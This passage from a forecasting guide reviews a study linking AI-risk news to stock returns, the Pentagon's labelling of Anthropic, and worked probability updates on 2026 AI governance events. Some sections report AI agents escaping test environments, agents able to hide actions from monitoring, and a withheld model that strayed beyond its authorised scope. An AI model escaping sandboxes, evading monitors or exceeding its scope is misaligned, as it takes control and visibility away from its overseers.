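A statistical model then grouped words that tend to appear together in the articles into 18 topics. An article can belong partly to several topics. Shen read the 20 most typical articles for each topic and kept the 14 topics in which at least five of those articles discussed harm from AI. Software compared the main words in each remaining topic with the descriptions of 24 kinds of harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that groups AI risks into seven domains. Only four of the domains matched any topic. For each of these four, Shen added up the relevant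 coverage every day and predicted each day's total from the previous day's. The difference between actual and predicted coverage is the surprise for that domain.

Next, Shen estimated how strongly each American share moved with each factor over three months and sorted the shares into five groups by sensitivity. The table compares the following month's returns for the most and least sensitive groups.

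| Factor | Topics it draws on | Monthly return gap | Gap after adjusting for standard factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 4 | −0.47% | −0.37% to −0.33% |
| Misinformation | 1 | 0.43% | 0.49% to 0.57% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 0.37% | 0.42% to 0.47% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 10 | −0.20% | −0.25% to −0.10% |

The adjusted gaps were statistically significant only for misinformation, and three of those five gaps were significant only at the 10% level. The gap for malicious use was nearly as large, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that misinformation differs from the other factors. A second method, which estimates the effects of all four factors together, gave stronger evidence. Misinformation was significant at the 5% level in all 30 versions, and no other factor was in any of them. However, the versions use largely the same shares and months, so they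 are not 30 independent tests.

Economists say a factor is priced when shares that tend to rise with it earn systematically different returns. Here, those shares earned more, which usually means investors see them as risky and want compensation for holding them. The higher returns don't mean share prices generally rose on days with a lot of news about the factor.

### Does the factor measure policy clarity?

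The largest peaks in the misinformation factor came mostly from governance news, including the development and passage of the EU AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore suggests that a rise in the factor means clearer AI policy. On this view, shares sensitive to the factor do badly when policy is uncertain, and investors demand a higher return for that risk.

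Shen arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results. Shen had predicted that misinformation was the factor most likely to be priced, partly because it could lead to new policies, but hadn't predicted whether sensitive shares would earn more or less. If they had earned less, one could have argued that governance news signals a threat of costly rules and that investors accept lower returns on shares that protect them from that threat.

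The factor is also less precise than its name suggests. It comes entirely from one topic, whose most common words include "trump", "tiktok", "election" and "biden". The match with the MIT catalogue only multiplies the coverage of that topic by 0.36, which can't change how the shares rank. So the factor measures how much the newspaper wrote about politics in articles that also mentioned AI and risk. Nine of the 20 typical articles that Shen read for this topic didn't discuss harm from AI.

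More coverage doesn't necessarily mean clearer policy. Signing an executive order and repealing it would both raise the factor, as would a long argument over what a law requires. An unexpected change in newspaper coverage also may not reflect a surprise about policy. Forecasters had almost no doubt that the EU would adopt the AI Act in May 2024, but a newspaper would still cover the vote.

If the factor tracked clarity, we might expect it to rise when a general index of economic policy uncertainty falls. The correlation between their daily changes is −0.045, which has the right sign but accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation. The correlation is almost the same for malicious use (−0.040), which isn't priced. This is only a weak objection, because AI would be a small part of an index that covers all economic policy.

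The timing also casts doubt on the clarity explanation. The misinformation factor was already priced before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and so before Biden's order, the British summit and the adoption of the AI Act. Europe had started drafting rules by then, so that explanation could still be right, but elections or political news in general could also explain the pricing.

It's also unclear how long the sensitivity lasts. The gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups shrank by about 95% in the month after Shen sorted the companies, so much of the original gap was probably noise. The five groups stayed in the same order, though, which they didn't for the other factors. High-sensitivity companies also tended to grow their assets quickly. That fits the clarity explanation, since earlier research found that companies invest less when policy is uncertain, but fast-growing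 companies could be sensitive to political news for many other reasons.

A better test would count only articles about AI rules. Readers who don't know the returns would mark each article as making policy clearer or less clear. If Shen is right, the two kinds of article should have opposite effects on returns.

None of the topics matched the catalogue's domain for AI safety failures, which includes dangerous system-level failures. Shen's results therefore can't show whether investors worry about the catastrophes that risk forecasts usually cover.

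### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given to an American company. Anthropic had no listed shares, but traders on a site called Ventuals could bet on what the company would be worth when it went public. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the value implied by these bets fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion within a day or two.

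On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then rose to 83%. It regained only half of what it had lost, although Astral Codex Ten treats the two markets as showing the same thing.

Traders had to work out how broadly the label applied. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of the company's computing power, have military contracts, so such a ban could have stopped Anthropic from training leading models. Anthropic replied that contractors only had to stop using its products in their work for the Pentagon, and most lawyers who commented seemed to agree. On that reading, Anthropic would lose perhaps 10% of its business. Prediction markets also gave the label only a 28% chance of surviving in court.

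If value is proportional to revenue, a 28% chance of losing 10% of the business should lower Anthropic's value by about 3%, or $15 billion. The initial fall was almost 14%. With a 28% chance of the label sticking, that fall would be reasonable only if traders thought the label would destroy about half the company's value. It seems more likely that they first took Hegseth's statement at face value and then changed their minds, though some may have panicked.

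The rebound to $550 billion could combine a real loss from the label with a gain from new customers, so it doesn't prove that the label was harmless. The dispute brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and its Claude app rose from 120th place in the App Store in January to first.

The Ventuals price is also much less reliable than a listed share's price. Ventuals traders were using a perpetual future, a contract with no expiry date that tracks an asset's value without requiring anyone to own the asset. When a listed share becomes too cheap, investors can buy it and gain a claim on the company's profits. Nobody on Ventuals could do that with Anthropic, so little would stop a few large bets from moving the price far from the company's real value.

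The price would matter to a timeline forecast only if Anthropic's losses slowed the whole field. If the company had lost its computing power, other developers might have rented that capacity and hired its researchers. The more important news for a risk forecast may be that the American government was willing to threaten a leading AI developer over contract terms. That could make companies more cautious about opposing the military, or make later safety rules easier to enforce. Anthropic's implied value could return to $550 billion in either case.

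## Worked updates on governance events of 2026

Headlines about a new policy combine several questions: how unexpected it was, how much it would matter, whether anyone will carry it out, and what it reveals about the technology. The procedure below addresses them one at a time.

1. Write down the forecast, with its date and definition.
2. Estimate how likely the event seemed just before the news. The remainder, up to 100%, is the surprise.
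3. Estimate how much the policy would change the forecast if people carried it out fully, compared with what they would have done anyway.
4. Multiply by the chance of follow-through, meaning that they do carry it out and don't reverse it.
5. Add the effect of anything the news reveals about AI capabilities or people's intentions.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs to get a range, and note which input changes the answer most.

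For a risk forecast, steps 2 to 5 amount to:

> change in risk = surprise × effect if carried out × chance of follow-through + effect of what the news reveals

The forecaster in these examples starts with a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2035, as in the licensing example. The events and dates are real, but her probabilities and effect sizes are illustrative.

### The EU's enforcement powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers had already been required since August 2025 to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to *The EU AI Act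 After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026).

The main doubt was whether legislators would postpone the 2 August start date for fining model developers. The amending law that entered into force on 27 July left that date unchanged, though it postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Anyone who had feared a postponement of the fines should have updated when the text of that law became clear, rather than waiting until 2 August.

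Suppose the forecaster was 97% sure the powers would start on time. She thinks there is a 50% chance that they will be used vigorously, which would lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points, from 5% to 4.7%. Her update on 2 August is 0.03 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0045 points. It is so small because the start only raised her probability from 97% to 100%. Even if vigorous use were certain and would lower the risk by a full point, the update would be only 0.03 points.

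She can learn more from what the Commission does with its powers. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the escapes of AI agents from company tests as the law's first real trial. On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had been filing incident reports but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

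If these steps raise her estimate of the chance of vigorous use from 50% to 60%, her risk forecast falls by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 points, almost seven times as much as on 2 August. The change is still tiny, and it depends mostly on the estimated 0.3-point effect of vigorous use. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during tests but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If courts disagree with the official, the Commission may have little power over the stage of development that worries many forecasters most, and the effect of vigorous use could be nearer 0.1 points.

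### What the Hugging Face study can show

She might also look for evidence that developers are complying. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, about a month after the fines became possible. The study collected about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), a million discussions and 73 million records of changes.

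Two coders read every match and discarded those that were irrelevant or not in English. Many false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language. That left 1,394 cards, or 0.033% of the total, plus 41 discussions and 132 changes. About 81% of the cards contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners claimed to comply, while others said that users were responsible for compliance.

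Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that a missing mention doesn't imply a violation, since a developer can publish a copyright policy or a training-data summary without naming the Act. Free open-source models below the law's threshold for "systemic risk" also have lighter duties. And nobody can tell from a single snapshot whether mentions became more common after August.

The study is even weaker evidence about frontier developers, the few companies with the most capable models. They sell access to most of those models through their own services and can send documents directly to the AI Office. Even if 50 frontier models had cards on the site and every card discussed the AI Act at length, the share would rise by only about 0.001 percentage points.

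Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that frontier developers are complying. She would have put the chance of mentions being this rare at 95% if the developers are complying and 97% if they aren't. The Bayes factor is 0.98, so her 70% falls to 69.6%. She would learn far more from a sample of the companies' submissions to the AI Office than from another four million cards.

### The White House accord

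On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that sets out four layers of control: internal safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

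Some kind of voluntary arrangement was fairly likely by then, because Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme in June for the government to examine frontier models before release, and his administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation. Suppose the forecaster had given such an accord a 40% chance, so the surprise is 60 points. She thinks it would lower the risk by 0.4 points if all six companies carried it out fully. That figure should exclude anything they would have done anyway, which may include testing by outside experts. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for the AI Act, told ECO that the Act already requires such testing for very capable models.

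With a 25% chance of follow-through, the accord lowers her risk forecast by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06 points. But it might also make a binding law less likely, because opponents can argue that companies are regulating themselves. If the accord lowers the chance of a federal law from 30% to 25%, and the law would reduce the risk by one point, her forecast rises by 0.05 points, leaving a net fall of 0.01 points.

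This estimate depends about equally on the chance of follow-through and on how much the accord reduces the chance of legislation. With a 50% chance of follow-through and no effect on legislation, the risk falls by 0.12 points. With a 10% chance of follow-through and a ten-point drop in the chance of a law, it rises by almost 0.08 points. The effect on legislation is harder to estimate. If the administration already opposed legislation, there may have been no law for the accord to displace, in which case the accord is slightly better than no accord.

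The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The commitments are still voluntary, but outsiders can at least check whether a company has named an auditor.

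Suppose the meeting raises her estimate of follow-through from 25% to 30%, which lowers the risk by another 0.02 points. She would go to 40% if all six companies met the December deadline and to 15% if any of them missed it. Her current estimate should equal the average of those two, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, so 30% implies a 60% chance that all six will meet the deadline (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%). If she thinks all six are almost certain to meet it, 30% is too low.

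### OpenAI's pause and the model it withheld

In September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. The company paused training of its most capable models. The forecast here is the forecaster's expected date of AGI, the average of all the dates she considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike the median, this average moves in proportion to changes in those probabilities.

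OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Even if every other developer had paused too, AGI would be delayed by only about 11 days.

A pause could matter more as a sign of longer ones to come. Suppose it raises her estimate of the chance of a six-month, industry-wide delay from 10% to 20%. The expected date moves later by:

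> (20% − 10%) × 6 months = 0.6 months

The 10% starting point already takes into account OpenAI's behaviour in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported then that the company had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and still had its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A forecaster who missed the August news would have found the September pause more surprising.

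The same announcement can also be evidence about capabilities. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained the tighter safeguards by citing the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

Suppose the forecaster includes this by considering two possibilities. If progress is fast, she expects AGI in 2031 on average, and if it is slow, in 2037. She gives the fast case a 40% chance. She thinks the September escape is 1.1 times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow, which raises the chance of the fast case to 42.3%. Because the two dates are 72 months apart, the expected date moves earlier by 0.023 × 72 = 1.7 months. After she subtracts the 0.6-month delay, the pause makes her expect AGI about 1.1 months *earlier*.

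The sign reverses at any Bayes factor above about 1.035, so very slight evidence of fast progress is enough to cancel the delay. The September escape may not have provided even that, because the model exploited a configuration mistake and the July attack on Hugging Face had already shown that OpenAI's agents could get out of a test environment. If she uses a factor of 1, the expected date moves later by the full 0.6 months. With factors between 1 and 1.2, and an increase of 5 to 20 points in the chance of a long delay, the shift ranges from 2.9 months earlier to 1.2 months later. The capability factor accounts for most of that range.

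The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed. If this lowers the chance of a six-month delay from 20% to 12%, it reverses about 0.5 months of the earlier 0.6-month update. A short pause may even make a long one less likely than it was before the pause, because it suggests that companies can return to work after fixing their security.

But the announcement also contained new evidence about capabilities. OpenAI had set teams of agents to attack its own research environment, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but hadn't released the corrected version. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet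 access over security risks* adds that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still connected the training environment to the outside. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access.

The number of vulnerabilities found at OpenAI should raise a risk forecast, while the repairs should lower it. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that agents could have used one weakness in OpenAI's internal system to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

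In late September the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can withhold a release without pausing training, so the decision needn't change forecasts of when a capability first exists. It may move the date later for questions that require a public system others can test.

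For her risk forecast, she weighs the failed tests against the company's caution. Suppose the failures are 1.2 times as likely if AI is on course for a catastrophe as if it isn't, and, given the failures, the decision to withhold the model is 0.9 times as likely. The combined factor is 1.08, which raises her estimate of the risk from 5% to 5.4%. If she had expected models to fail such tests and used 1.05 instead of 1.2, her estimate would fall to 4.7%. Whether it rises or falls depends mainly on how surprising the failures were to her, which she can't judge from the decision to withhold the model.

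### The US–China dialogue

After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The announcement wasn't a complete surprise, because China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had reported four days earlier that negotiators were already discussing AI.

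If the forecaster gave a formal dialogue a 40% chance before that report and a 70% chance after it, the surprise on 25 September is 30 points.

A dialogue can't slow AI down by itself, so the natural forecast to update is the one for risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's stated aims include a channel for warning the other side about serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models before release. The forecaster thinks that if all of this worked, it would lower the risk by 0.5 points. She gives it a 20% chance of working when needed, so her update is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03 points. Follow-through matters most to this result, since a 5% chance of working would make the update less than 0.01 points and a 50% chance would make it about 0.08.

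The evidence on follow-through since September is mixed. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before his trip to China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. But on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and the changed political situation in Washington will test the détente.

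The leaders discussed human control of AI at the Shenzhen meeting, but the two governments described the discussion differently. Bessent said they had agreed that AI shouldn't take major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general: the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It's unclear whether the meeting counted as the dialogue's first session.

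The next tests are the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects the two leaders to meet again, and the expiry of their trade truce on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses and the incident channel keeps working, she should raise her 20% considerably, because officials will have shown that they use it even when relations are bad.

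### Calculated and observed updates

| Event | Central update | Range | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers take effect | Risk down 0.005 points | 0 to 0.03 down | How expected the date was |
| EU starts using its powers | Risk down 0.03 points | 0 to 0.15 down | Effect of vigorous use |
| White House accord | Risk down 0.01 points | 0.12 down to 0.08 up | Follow-through, and any effect on legislation |
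| OpenAI's pause | AGI 1.1 months earlier | 2.9 earlier to 1.2 later | Evidence about capabilities |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Risk up 0.4 points | 0.3 down to 0.8 up | How expected the failed tests were |
| US–China dialogue | Risk down 0.03 points | 0.01 to 0.08 down | Follow-through |

Rounding to whole percentages would hide all of the central changes in risk.

Metaculus' median date for weakly general AI shifted by almost 12 months between late July and late October, a period that includes all four events. The forecaster's calculation gives a shift of about one month, and less once the news of 23 October has reduced the chance of a long delay. To get 12 months from the pause alone, she would need a Bayes factor of about 2 for fast progress, which is a lot to infer from a configuration error. The comparison is rough because she uses an expected date and Metaculus reports a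 median. The models released in those months more plausibly caused most of the Metaculus shift.

On 10 October, Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). According to the article, people had considered this scenario fringe only months before. But without a price from just before OpenAI's pause, we can't tell how much of the rise OpenAI's pause caused.

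The article also warns that a pause of any length would hurt suppliers of chips and power. But a high probability of a pause can leave a timeline almost unchanged. If Anthropic's pause lasted 11 days, as OpenAI's did, a 40% chance of it would imply an expected delay of 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 days at one company.

### Common errors

Readers can easily count the US–China dialogue several times. The White House announced it in September, and on 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the countries had launched it. The leaders made their statements in Shenzhen eight days later. Suppose a reader treats each of these as a new agreement to which he had given a 30% chance. Using the forecaster's other inputs, he lowers his risk forecast by 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.07 points each time, or 0.21 in total, which is seven times her update on 25 September. The later reports contained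 some new details, but these should change only his estimate of follow-through.

The Commission's questions of 6 November were also reported more than once. ECO covered them on 9 November, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) included them among its main items on 24 November. Forecasters can avoid counting the same event twice by keeping a dated list of events and matching each article to an entry before changing any forecast.

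Readers also tend to judge an event's importance by the volume of coverage, even when much of it comes from one source. The Straits Times, Business Standard and The Tribune reported that OpenAI had resumed training, using copy from Reuters, Bloomberg and the Indian agency ANI, but all three relied mainly on the same company statement. On Hugging Face, one user opened 10 of the 15 discussions that alleged violations of the AI Act, and in three cases other users reported that person as a spammer.

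The wording of coverage can mislead too. Punto Informatico called the Commission's requests for information an investigation, but Virkkunen explained in November that requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. Someone who reads "investigation" may greatly overestimate the chance of a fine.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications wherever the law allows. A sudden increase in officials' use of the term because of this order is not evidence that superintelligence is close. Software that measures concern about advanced AI by counting words in the news would mistake the change in wording for a rise in concern.

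Finally, people update on events that were scheduled months in advance. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The start date was no surprise. The Commission's decision that day to ask Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps was less predictable, but it has almost no bearing on AGI timelines.

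If one of the accord's signatories hasn't hired an auditor by the 31 December deadline, the forecaster lowers her estimate of follow-through from 30% to 15% and raises her risk forecast by 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 points. That change is small, but six times as large as her net update when the companies signed.
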